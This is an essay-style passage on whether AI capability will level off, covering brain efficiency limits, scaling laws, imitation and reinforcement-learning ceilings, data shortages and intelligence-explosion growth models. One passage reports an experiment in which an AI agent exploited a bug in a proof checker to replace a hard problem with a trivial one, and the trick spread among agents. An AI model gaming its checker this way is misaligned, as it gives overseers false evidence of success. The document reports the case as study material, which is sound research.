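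The proof shows that a limit exists but gives almost no information about where it is. A chip with 100 gigabytes of memory has about $8 \times 10^{11}$ bits, so the number of possible programs has about 240 billion digits. Researchers could improve their software for a very long time without trying more than a tiny fraction of them. Eth and Davidson add that progress might slow well before this limit or reach a different limit first.

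They still expect the limit to be far above the first AI systems that can automate AI research, which they picture as roughly able to replace human researchers. They argue that people are presumably just the first beings on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and not the most intelligent possible. Human abilities vary widely, and humanity still gains from a growing population, specialisation and culture. Developers will also probably train those AI systems with far more computation than a human brain uses by adulthood, so training should have room to become more efficient.

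The last of these reasons holds even with the lower figure for GPT-6, which is still a thousand times the estimate for a human lifetime. The gains from population and culture are weaker evidence about software, because they show what groups can achieve, not how good a single program can be. The argument about being first resembles Chalmers's doubt that evolution had just reached an upper bound. It makes a limit exactly at the human level unlikely, but it gives no way to tell whether the room above that level is one order of magnitude or ten.

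### Is the brain already near the limit?

Forethought assumes that the brain performs $10^{15}$ operations a second on 10 watts. That is $10^{14}$ operations per joule, more than five orders of magnitude below Landauer's limit. Yudkowsky has put the gap at about six orders of magnitude.

Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) makes the most detailed case that the brain is much closer to the physical limits than Yudkowsky claims. Cannell estimates that the brain's energy use is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for its size. If he is right, AI hardware will match the brain's efficiency only when conventional chips have almost stopped improving. Yudkowsky's view would allow about a millionfold improvement after that.

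At room temperature, Landauer's minimum is about 0.02 electronvolts per bit (an electronvolt is the energy one electron gains across one volt). Cannell calculates that a switch using that little energy ends up in the wrong state 49% of the time. Raising the energy to 0.1 electronvolts cuts the error rate to 1%, but he says a fast, reliable computer needs about 1 electronvolt, some 50 times the minimum.

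He then turns to wiring, which takes up most of the volume of both brains and chips. He models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that a signal uses the minimum energy at every tile. This predicts roughly the energy that engineers measure in real chips, and about 1 watt for the brain's wiring. The synapses, the junctions between neurons, need another 0.1 to 1 watt, because each works like an analogue multiplier and must move about 100,000 charged particles to be precise enough. The whole brain runs on about 10 watts, so there seems to be little room to reduce its energy use.

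The same reasoning would explain why the brain is large and slow. Cannell calculates that if it were a tenth as wide and used the same power, it would heat up to about 1,180 kelvin without active cooling. Running its design a million times faster would take about 10 megawatts. Working slowly lets the brain use an enormous memory all at once on very little power.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by DaemonicSigil, objects that thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit but none for moving it. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Reliability doesn't have to use up 50 times the minimum energy either, because a machine can store a bit at high energy and recover most of that energy later. A computer can also multiply digitally instead of with noisy analogue parts. DaemonicSigil estimates that the minimum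 for a digital 8-bit multiplication is below 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analogue version.

Cannell helped to fund a prize for the best technical arguments about his claims. The award post describes how a contestant called spxtr tested the wiring model by calculating how much heat a 100-metre coaxial cable loses when it carries a 1-watt signal. The cable loses about 0.05 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule) per bit per millimetre, which is about 200 times less than Cannell's bound of 10. A cable is much too thick to use inside a chip, but the example shows that the bound isn't a law of physics. spxtr attributes the high energy use of real chips to engineering constraints.

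Another winner, Steven Byrnes, rejected the tile model. He argued that the voltage on a short wire rises everywhere at once, so the signal isn't a bit that one tile copies to the next. The organiser, a layman who had once given a talk on Cannell's perspective, was "much more skeptical" afterwards.

Physicists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed for Carlsmith's report took a similar view. Jess Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit (*Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020). David Wolpert notes that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon, the long fibre that carries its signals (*A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020). Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that human axons may be about as small as physics allows. That seems to favour Cannell, but it concerns a different limit,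 on how far living cells can shrink.

In the comments on DaemonicSigil's post, Cannell agreed with another reader that he should say "limits for conventional computation". He considers reversible computers a distant prospect that hardly anyone is working on. His critics' argument about thermodynamics is stronger than his, but his narrower claim about ordinary chips may still be right. He estimated that the graphics chips of 2021 were one or two orders of magnitude from their practical limits, which is close to Forethought's figure of about two for the present kind of chip.

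### Ability per watt

Even if Cannell is right about the brain, his limit applies only to how much thinking a machine can do per watt. A brain has to run on about 10 watts, but a data centre can use a billion. At the brain's efficiency, such a data centre could power 100 million artificial brains. At the 1,000 watts per brain that Cannell thought feasible with the GPUs of the time, it could still power a million, many more than the tens of thousands of experts that an ASI must outperform. He calculates that the world's power supply could eventually support up to a trillion brain-scale agents.

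A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* compares brains and machines to birds and planes. A machine may be less efficient than the brain by one measure, such as thought per watt, but much more efficient by another that matters more to its owners.

Cannell's view would lower Forethought's totals much further if it also applied to software. He believes the brain's learning methods are close to the best possible, though he admits this argument is "softer and less quantitative". He notes that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached the level of Go champions after about 40,000 games, roughly as many as a professional plays in ten years. He also calculates that a lifetime of experience contains about $10^{15}$ bits, about as many as the brain's synapses can store. He thinks this match suggests an efficient design, whereas Forethought considers the brain undertrained.

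If he is right about both hardware and software, AI could still gain three orders of magnitude by learning as efficiently as the brain, two from better conventional chips and five from more chips on Earth. That makes ten orders of magnitude, or a factor of ten billion, without reversible computing or power stations in space. But five of those orders of magnitude depend on building more chips and supplying them with energy, which is slow and expensive, and without that expansion AI would gain only the other five.

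### How much ability would the extra compute buy?

All these totals measure inputs to AI. Genewein and colleagues think hard limits or diminishing returns in effective compute might determine how intelligent machines can become, but nobody knows how much ability 12 more orders of magnitude would add.

The answer depends heavily on how ability responds to compute. Let $C$ be effective compute as a multiple of today's, and suppose that the first tenfold increase doubles ability. If returns are logarithmic, every further tenfold increase adds the same amount again:

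$$A = 1 + \log_{10} C$$

If returns follow a power law, every further tenfold increase doubles ability again:

$$A = C^{0.301}$$

| Orders of magnitude gained | Ability with logarithmic returns | Ability with power-law returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 12 | 13 | 4,096 |
| 23 | 24 | 8.4 million |
| 32 | 33 | 4.3 billion |

The choice of equation matters more than most disputes about physics. If returns are logarithmic, using the Sun's entire output would raise ability only about as much as a 100,000-fold increase would under the power law.

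Experience doesn't settle which equation is right. Genewein and colleagues note that scaling laws, equations that relate a model's performance to the compute used to build it, have predicted improvements well over limited ranges but have sometimes broken down. The apparent relationship also depends on how ability is measured. METR's time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, roughly as fast as effective compute, so ability looks proportional to compute by that measure. The same kind of progress would look logarithmic if measured by chess ratings. And where chaos limits prediction, each tenfold gain in accuracy really does add only a fixed number of days to how far ahead one can forecast.

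It is also unsafe to extend a recent trend this far. If time horizons stayed proportional to effective compute, 12 orders of magnitude would lengthen a 12-hour horizon to about six billion working years. Nobody knows what a task of that length would be, or how to check whether a machine had done it.

Effective compute becomes an unreliable unit at these distances. Researchers measure a software gain by how much less computing a new method needs to match an old one. Twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute therefore means a system as good as today's methods would produce with a trillion times more hardware. If today's methods would level off long before that, most of the increase would add very little capability. If a new method can do things the old one couldn't do with any amount of hardware, no multiple of effective compute describes the gain.

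## Do today's training methods level off near human level?

Extra computing power helps little if training methods stop improving models beyond some level of ability. According to one argument, that level is close to human ability. Language models start by learning to predict text that people wrote, and a perfect predictor of human writing would write as people do, mistakes included. More compute and data would therefore bring a model closer to human ability but not past it.

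This argument depends on two doubtful assumptions: that the best possible predictor is only as skilled as the people it predicts, and that training consists of imitation.

### The floor under prediction error

Developers measure prediction by its loss. If a model gave probability $p$ to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, its loss on that token is $-\ln p$, and lower is better. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), often called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced, fitted a formula for the average loss to the results of many training runs:

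$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. The other symbols are fitted constants. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the two fractions shrink towards zero and the loss approaches $E$, the irreducible loss. The paper interprets $E$ as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain even for an ideal predictor. For example, if a sentence reports the result of a fair coin toss, no predictor can do better than to give each result a probability of 50%, for a loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.69.

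$E$ is a limit on how predictable text is. It doesn't show how skilled a model would have to be to reach that limit, and the model may need much more skill than the people who wrote the text. Suppose someone multiplies two large prime numbers and writes down the product, followed by the two primes. The writer only had to multiply, but a model that reads the product and predicts the primes has to factorise it, which is far harder. A chemist can measure the yield of a reaction and report it in a paper. To predict that number from the preceding paragraphs, a model would need to understand the reaction better than the chemist had to.

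So training on human text can reward superhuman prediction but may not produce it. Lists of products and their factors are a tiny fraction of all text, and a model could come very close to $E$ without learning to factorise. A good predictor's skill also may not show in its output, because the best prediction of a beginner's next chess move is often a bad move.

The value of $E$ is an extrapolation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict larger ones. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the two widened.

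### Outplaying the teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to test whether a pure imitator can beat the people it imitates. They trained small language models on about a billion games from the website Lichess to predict the next character in the written record of each game. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. The models received neither the rules nor a view of the board. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three of its weaker levels, to establish the model's rating.

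The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and 1,300 both reached about 1,500. The one trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players.

The improvement depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks among its options. At a temperature of 1, it picks each move as often as the players in its data would. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified case, such a model cannot beat the best of those players, because its results are an average of theirs. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players.

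Suppose each player finds the best move in a position 40% of the time, and the mistakes are so scattered that no single wrong move is played more than 10% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the model also plays the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it always plays the most common move, which here is the best one. But if 60% of the players make the same mistake, the model makes that mistake every time.

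The method therefore works only if its teachers make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that moves in common positions varied less among the games with higher rating limits, which they suggest is why the third model failed to improve on its teachers. In the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Much of the benefit came from a few positions, probably those in which a weak player would blunder.

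Zhang and colleagues also prove that a model can outdo its teachers when each is an expert in one area and guesses elsewhere. This is closer to the case of a language model, which learns from doctors, lawyers and plumbers. Imitation alone could produce a model that gives the best common answer in every field, which no individual can do. But a vote among players can't select a move that none of them considers. Zhang and colleagues say that their models removed errors and showed no evidence of finding solutions beyond a human expert's. Imitation therefore does have a ceiling, but it is somewhat above the level of the individuals who supplied the data.

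### Fitted ceilings in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts rather than by imitation. It tries a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers now spend heavily on this method. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3 at more than tenfold.

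They spent over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to find out how performance rises with compute. Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and a collection of 53,000 mathematics problems, of which they held back 1,000 for testing. They fitted an S-curve to the pass rate $R$, the share of attempts that succeed:

$$R = R_0 + (K - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

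$C$ is the compute spent so far, $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, and $K$ is the fitted ceiling, which the paper calls $A$. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. In one comparison $B$ was about 2, so three times the midpoint compute yields 90% of the gain and ten times yields 99%.

The curves predicted well. In the longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the next 50,000 followed it closely. The fitted ceiling for their best recipe was 0.61, meaning that with unlimited compute the model would succeed in 61% of attempts at problems like those it trained on. That ceiling depends on the model, the problems and the recipe, not on human ability, and it moved when the recipe changed.

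| Change to the recipe | Fitted ceiling | Speed of approach |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | Little benefit reported |
| A different formula for learning from each attempt | Rose by a large margin | Faster |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Rose | Slower at first |
| Larger batches of problems | Rose | Slower at first |
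| A much larger model | Rose by a large margin | Overtook the small model's result with a sixth of the compute |
| Generating new attempts without pausing for each update | About the same | Much faster |
| A different way of rescaling rewards | About the same | About the same |

The increase from 0.52 to 0.61 came from fixing small rounding differences between the software that generated answers and the software that learned from them. A curve fitted before that fix would have shown a ceiling of 0.52 that was due to those rounding differences.

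But the effects don't simply add up. When Khatri and colleagues started from the finished recipe and undid one change at a time, most versions reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they approached it. Repeated runs of the same recipe varied by about 0.02, so small differences between ceilings mean little.

The fitted ceiling has the same weakness as other S-curves if the data stop too early. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of training. One was the S-curve, and the other was a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. The two were often almost indistinguishable. The researchers then trained for another 150 steps. A model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and programming bent towards a plateau.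 (The straight line can't continue for ever either, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%.)

The ceiling also depends on the training that comes before reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained models of up to a billion parameters on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model's loss at the end of training on human games predicted how well it would do after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more games improved faster. If language models behave the same way, a plateau in reinforcement learning is partly due to the base model, and a better base model would raise it.

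### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Reinforcement learning might teach a model methods that its base model never uses, or it might just make the model use its existing methods more reliably. In the second case, the imitation ceiling would still apply, because the base model learned its methods from human text.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two by allowing many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

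$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

In a hypothetical example, a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test. Reinforcement learning raises that chance to 90% for six in ten of the problems and lowers it to zero for the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 54% |
| 16 | 28% | 60% |
| 64 | 73% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful, but the base model can solve more of the problems when both get many attempts. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts at each problem. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on single attempts from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within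 256 attempts.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one attempt with sound reasoning for 24 of them. They also found that the trained model's solutions were ones its base model was already likely to write. They concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can solve, at least with current methods. Training on a stronger model's written solutions did widen the range of solvable problems, and they thought that longer training or interaction with an environment might too.

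Some later work supports this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. The paper does not rule out modest gains in reasoning with long enough training.

Cheng and colleagues found that training can either raise or lower the number of problems a model solves when given many attempts. After training on mathematics, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters solved fewer problems from a 2024 mathematics competition within 1,024 attempts, though it did better on single attempts. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training reversed the effect on a programming test.

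The base model and the model trained with reinforcement learning each answered 240 questions 16 times. Training reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. For one programming problem, the base model compared every pair of positions all 16 times, while the trained model used a faster search in 11 of its 16 answers.

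Sixteen answers are too few to show that the base model couldn't have used the faster search. If the model used a strategy in 5% of its answers, that strategy would still be absent from 44% of sixteen-answer samples. Cheng and colleagues also prove that the range of problems solved can widen even when training only makes rare strategies more common.

More attempts would not fully settle whether an ability is new, because the answer depends on how many attempts people are willing to count. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a new ability as solving a problem that the base model could not solve with *unlimited* attempts. But a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any answer. Yue and colleagues concede that random typing would do the same.

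Training may raise the level at which progress plateaus just by making models more reliable. On a task with 20 consecutive steps, a base model that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it succeeds in 82% of attempts. The base model could already do every step, but only the trained model can do the whole task in practice. Yue and colleagues give good evidence that short training on small models adds few new ideas, but this doesn't imply a low ceiling on what models can accomplish, because long tasks consist largely of known steps in new combinations.

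### Progress that depends on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning has a different weakness because it needs a score. In the usual method, the model learns from the difference between each attempt's score and the average score for the same problem. If the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and they all fail or all succeed, every difference is zero and it learns nothing. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, only about 0.16% of groups of 16 will include a success.

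Training works best on problems at the limit of what a model can do, so developers have to keep supplying harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) finds that limit by repeated sampling, has a teacher give guidance on problems near or beyond it, and then uses reinforcement learning so that the model uses the new methods reliably. This improved results in three families of models, both on single attempts and within 256 attempts. But the method needs a teacher that can already help with the problem, and the world's most advanced model may not have one.

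In mathematics and programming, the checker doesn't have to be as capable as the model. A short program can test whether a long piece of software works, and the rules of a game decide who won, which is how game-playing systems could surpass their human teachers. Checks like these don't limit a model to human level. But for a legal strategy, a history book or a plan to reorganise a hospital, a person has to judge the result or wait years to see it. Once a model's answers are better than its judges can recognise, their scores no longer help it improve. People can usually judge better work than they can produce, so the limit set by human judgement would be somewhat above the best human performers.

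If progress requires checkable answers, AI could far surpass people at writing proofs and programs but level off near human level at other tasks. That would fall short of superintelligence, which requires outperforming people on virtually all tasks. Whether this happens depends largely on whether skills learned from checkable problems carry over to other work. Cheng and colleagues trained two different models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many tasks in other fields, one improved while the other got worse. These were short runs on fairly small models, so the results are evidence that transfer is unreliable at that scale but are only weak evidence about the largest systems.

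Genewein and colleagues describe a broader "Evaluation Problem". Nobody knows how to build tests that measure general ability above human level, give frequent feedback and keep up with fast-improving systems. They warn that without such tests, progress could stall, or systems could learn to exploit faults in the scoring. They cite a 2026 experiment by Paglieri and colleagues, in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, which suggests that AI could help police its own tests.

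Genewein and colleagues suggest having AI systems compete with each other or scoring them on open-ended goals such as scientific progress. A contest can keep getting harder as the systems improve, but somebody has to find contests that require general intelligence. Scientific progress does require it, but the feedback is slow and sparse.

### Running out of text

A shortage of training data, which Genewein and colleagues call the "data wall", could also hold models back, and the Chinchilla formula shows how. If $D$ stops growing while developers keep enlarging their models, the fraction with $N$ in it vanishes and the loss stops at

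$$E + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

This is above the irreducible loss, so a shortage of text could cause a plateau well before prediction becomes perfect. If $\beta$ were 0.3, ten times as much text would halve the remaining excess. Genewein and colleagues say that models are growing faster than the supply of useful new text, and cite an estimate that this supply could run out within this decade.

Models can generate more training text, but training each generation on the last one's raw output can make performance stall or get worse. Using extra compute to improve the output first works better. For example, a model might try a problem a thousand times and keep the solutions that pass a check. A successor trained on those solutions would start from a level that its predecessor reached only by long search. Simulations and interaction with users also provide data, and reinforcement learning can reuse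 the same questions many times, as Khatri and colleagues did.

Genewein and colleagues expect a shortage of data to slow progress rather than stop it, though they can't rule out a more severe effect. Their optimism is most justified where a program can tell good output from bad. Elsewhere, it is harder to replace human text with generated text because the quality of the generated text is hard to judge.

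### The abstraction barrier

Another possible barrier is that models trained on human writing inherit human concepts and can only recombine them, as Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the DeepMind study, argues. People formed concepts such as force by observing the world and experimenting on it, while a model receives the finished concept in words. In his view, computation can't discover basic new concepts without an experiencing agent that connects symbols to physical reality.

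Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on the usual amount of text, but limiting that text to scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model would work out general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism to build on.

That seems right, but no individual of that period could have done it either. It took generations of people with telescopes, clocks and laboratories. A fairer comparison would give thousands of copies of the model the same instruments and let them record and build on their results. If they still failed, it would be because they couldn't form concepts, whereas the original thought experiment might only show that nobody can do physics without measurements.

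If models can't form new concepts at all, a single system might level off around human level, and its advantages would be speed and memory. Genewein and colleagues think large groups of such systems could still go far beyond human level. If models only need access to the world to form new concepts, they could keep improving, but no faster than experiments allow.

### Results on open mathematical problems

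Open problems in mathematics test the imitation ceiling directly, because no human text contains the answers. Besides OpenAI's manuscripts and its Navier–Stokes proof, Genewein and colleagues list a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. They also list faster ways to multiply matrices, which came from AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic test keeps the best.

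Many of the manuscripts, like the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, are in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A Lean proof is strong evidence, but it establishes only the statement as written in Lean. A mathematician still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem, and that the result is new and worth having. Calculating a success rate from the number of manuscripts also requires knowing how many problems the model tried.

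If the formally checked results hold up, they are evidence against a strict imitation ceiling in mathematics. They are much weaker evidence about fields where answers can't be checked automatically, because reinforcement learning gets its clearest signal in mathematics and generated data are easiest to filter there. We would expect success in mathematics even if progress depended on checkable answers.

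They also don't remove the abstraction barrier. People posed the best-known of these problems, in terms that people had defined. Better evidence against the barrier would be a model inventing a concept that mathematicians adopted because it made their own problems easier. Few mathematicians ever do that, so a model that never did could still be better at mathematics than almost everyone.

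## Does AI that improves AI raise the plateau or only bring it sooner?

AI systems already do part of the work of AI research. If they take over more of it, progress could reach the same ceiling sooner, or new methods could raise the ceiling. In Ord's example of the first effect, AI makes research ten times faster and changes nothing else. Each year would then bring as much progress as people alone would have made in a decade. Progress would level off sooner, but at the same height.

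AI can raise the plateau only where a better method would raise the limit on progress, as it would for training methods and chip technologies. But human researchers might eventually have found the same method. AI therefore raises the plateau only if people would otherwise have stopped at a lower level, either because the problems became too hard or because nobody wanted to pay for the next step, as with the airspeed record.

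### The growth equation

Ord starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research improves technology:

$$dA/dt = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

In recent work on AI, $A$ is the efficiency of software, meaning the work it does per unit of computing power. $L$ is the number of researchers, and $\delta$ is the productivity of each.

The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If it is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only 52%. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If it is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of $A$ cuts the percentage growth rate by 29%.

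Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, using a fixed amount of computing power $C$. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many of these artificial researchers on the same chips, so

$$L = CA$$

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

$$dA/dt = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

This has the form $dA/dt = kA^r$, with

$$r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, $r$ is above 1. The artificial workforce then grows fast enough to more than offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, and growth is hyperbolic. If $\lambda$ is smaller, $r$ is below 1 and each doubling takes longer than the last.

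The equation has no ceiling. Even with $r$ below 1, $A$ eventually passes every level, and Ord points out that diminishing returns alone can never stop growth in a model of this kind. A plateau has to come from an extra term, for example

$$dA/dt = kA^r(1 - A/K)$$

Here $r$ and $K$ are separate numbers, so you can't work out one by measuring the other. The table shows how long $A$ would take to reach an assumed ceiling a trillion times its starting level if the first doubling took a year and growth followed the simple equation until it stopped abruptly there.

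| $r$ | Years to reach the ceiling |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 1,700 |
| 1 | 40 |
| 1.1 | 14 |
| 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 2 |

All five curves end at the same height, but a weak loop could leave AI far below its ceiling for centuries. With $r$ at 0.8, software would be about 43,000 times more efficient after 50 years, and people might give up on improving it long before it gained the remaining factor of more than 20 million. In that case, a stronger loop would raise the final level without raising the ceiling.

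A rise in $A$ in this equation also means only more copies of a system whose ability stays the same, so Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". He considers this something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, but nobody has an equally well-developed equation for that.

### Generation time

Differential equations treat improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds. Somebody has to design a new model, train it and test it before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

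If the generation time is constant, $A$ can't become infinite by any date, because only a finite number of rounds fit into a finite time and each adds a finite amount. Suppose each round adds $A^2$ to $A$, which would produce a singularity in a continuous model. Starting from 1, five rounds give 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is faster than exponential growth, but every value is finite.

A singularity requires infinitely many rounds of improvement in a finite time, so the rounds must shorten fast enough for their total length to stay finite. In a toy model from 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff supposed that AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The infinitely many doublings take four years in total.

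Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If no generation in Solomonoff's model can take less than a month, the first five doublings still take 46.5 months, but after that computers double in speed once a month. If the ceiling is about a million times the starting speed, or 20 doublings, computers reach it after 61.5 months instead of 48. The one-month minimum removes the singularity and delays the plateau by a little over a year, but doesn't change its height.

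A round of improvement takes much longer in some parts of AI development than in others. In Ord's examples, replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, while finding a better way to train models takes months. Redesigning the software around a finished model can take seconds, but he expects the gains from that to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. The slower kinds of improvement therefore matter more for how high the plateau is. A burst of software progress could level off years before a new chip technology was ready to raise it.

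### The phases of an explosion

Ord finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and $A$ grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI does more and more of the research, the generation time falls, and growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time can't fall any further, so $A$ grows exponentially again, at a machine's pace.
4. $A$ approaches its ceiling, and growth slows to a stop.

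This path assumes that each round improves $A$ by a constant percentage. Other assumptions would change the shape of the phases, but a limit on how fast $A$ grows could still come before a limit on how high it can go.

A hyperbolic equation might describe the second phase well for only a short time, yet cover a large range of ability. A hyperbola that starts at 1 and becomes infinite after ten years reaches 10 after nine years and a million about five minutes before the ten years end. If the real curve followed it that far before bending, the equation would have been useful for ten years and across six orders of magnitude, five of them in the last year.

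The plateau might also come with little warning. Suppose $A$ doubles every month in the third phase and then levels off along a logistic curve. It would go from 1% of its ceiling to the inflection point in less than seven months. For most of that time, its growth would look exponential.

### Davidson and Houlden's estimates

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden start from AI that can do all AI research and ask how far software could improve without more chips. They choose ranges for three unknown quantities and run many simulations with values drawn from those ranges.

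| Unknown quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| How many times faster software improves once AI does all the research | 2 to 32 |
| Return to research, $\lambda/\beta$ | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Room for software to improve | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude |

The return to research is above 1 exactly when Ord's $r$ is. In the simulations, this return falls as software approaches its limits, which produces the plateau.

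Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software alone compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten. Three years of progress at the recent pace is roughly three orders of magnitude of effective compute, at most half of the orders of magnitude they estimate remain before software reaches its limits. So their central forecast is a large burst of progress, with software still well short of its limits after a year.

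The height of the plateau is an input to the model, so the simulations can't show whether self-improvement raises it. That height also depends on speculative estimates of how far learning could improve on the brain's.

### Do diminishing returns stop the explosion?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) criticises the hypothesis that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude, until machines exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect such growth to last.

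He thinks fast growth in the past isn't enough to show that growth will continue. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 predicted it would become infinite in 2026. But by 2019, the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad also expects good ideas in AI to become harder to find, as they have in other fields. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. The capacity of computer chips kept doubling about every two years, in line with Moore's law, but only because companies put far more labour and capital into research. The productivity of that research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

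These examples show that $\beta$ is above zero, which is already an assumption of Jones's equation. An explosion depends on whether $\beta$ exceeds $\lambda$, and Thorstad's figures for chips suggest that $\beta$ was much smaller. At one doubling every two years, capacity rose about three-millionfold over those 43 years, while the research effort needed to maintain that pace rose only 18-fold. That implies a return to research of about 5. If research effort had grown in proportion to chip capacity, progress would have accelerated sharply.

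The calculation shows that falling research productivity is compatible with explosive growth. It doesn't prove that AI could have caused such an acceleration, because research on chips needs laboratories and factories as well as thinking, and faster chips don't automatically supply them. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from empirical evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research.

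The evidence is less clear for software than for chips. *Rebooting the singularity*, a draft by Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, included an estimate of the return to research in linear programming, a standard method for finding the best plan under constraints. The corrected 90% confidence interval was 0.82 to 2.42. Growth would slow down at the bottom of that range and explode at the top.

The same reader questioned whether a thousand copies of an AI researcher would be worth a thousand researchers. Copies share blind spots, and the reader thought a company staffed by clones of one engineer would suffer from groupthink. Kirk-Giannini replied that the copies could retrain and develop new ideas, and that a company hiring a thousand different people has to accept weaker candidates as it hires more. In Jones's equation, groupthink would lower $\lambda$, so the objection could matter even if the first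 few copies were as useful as new colleagues.

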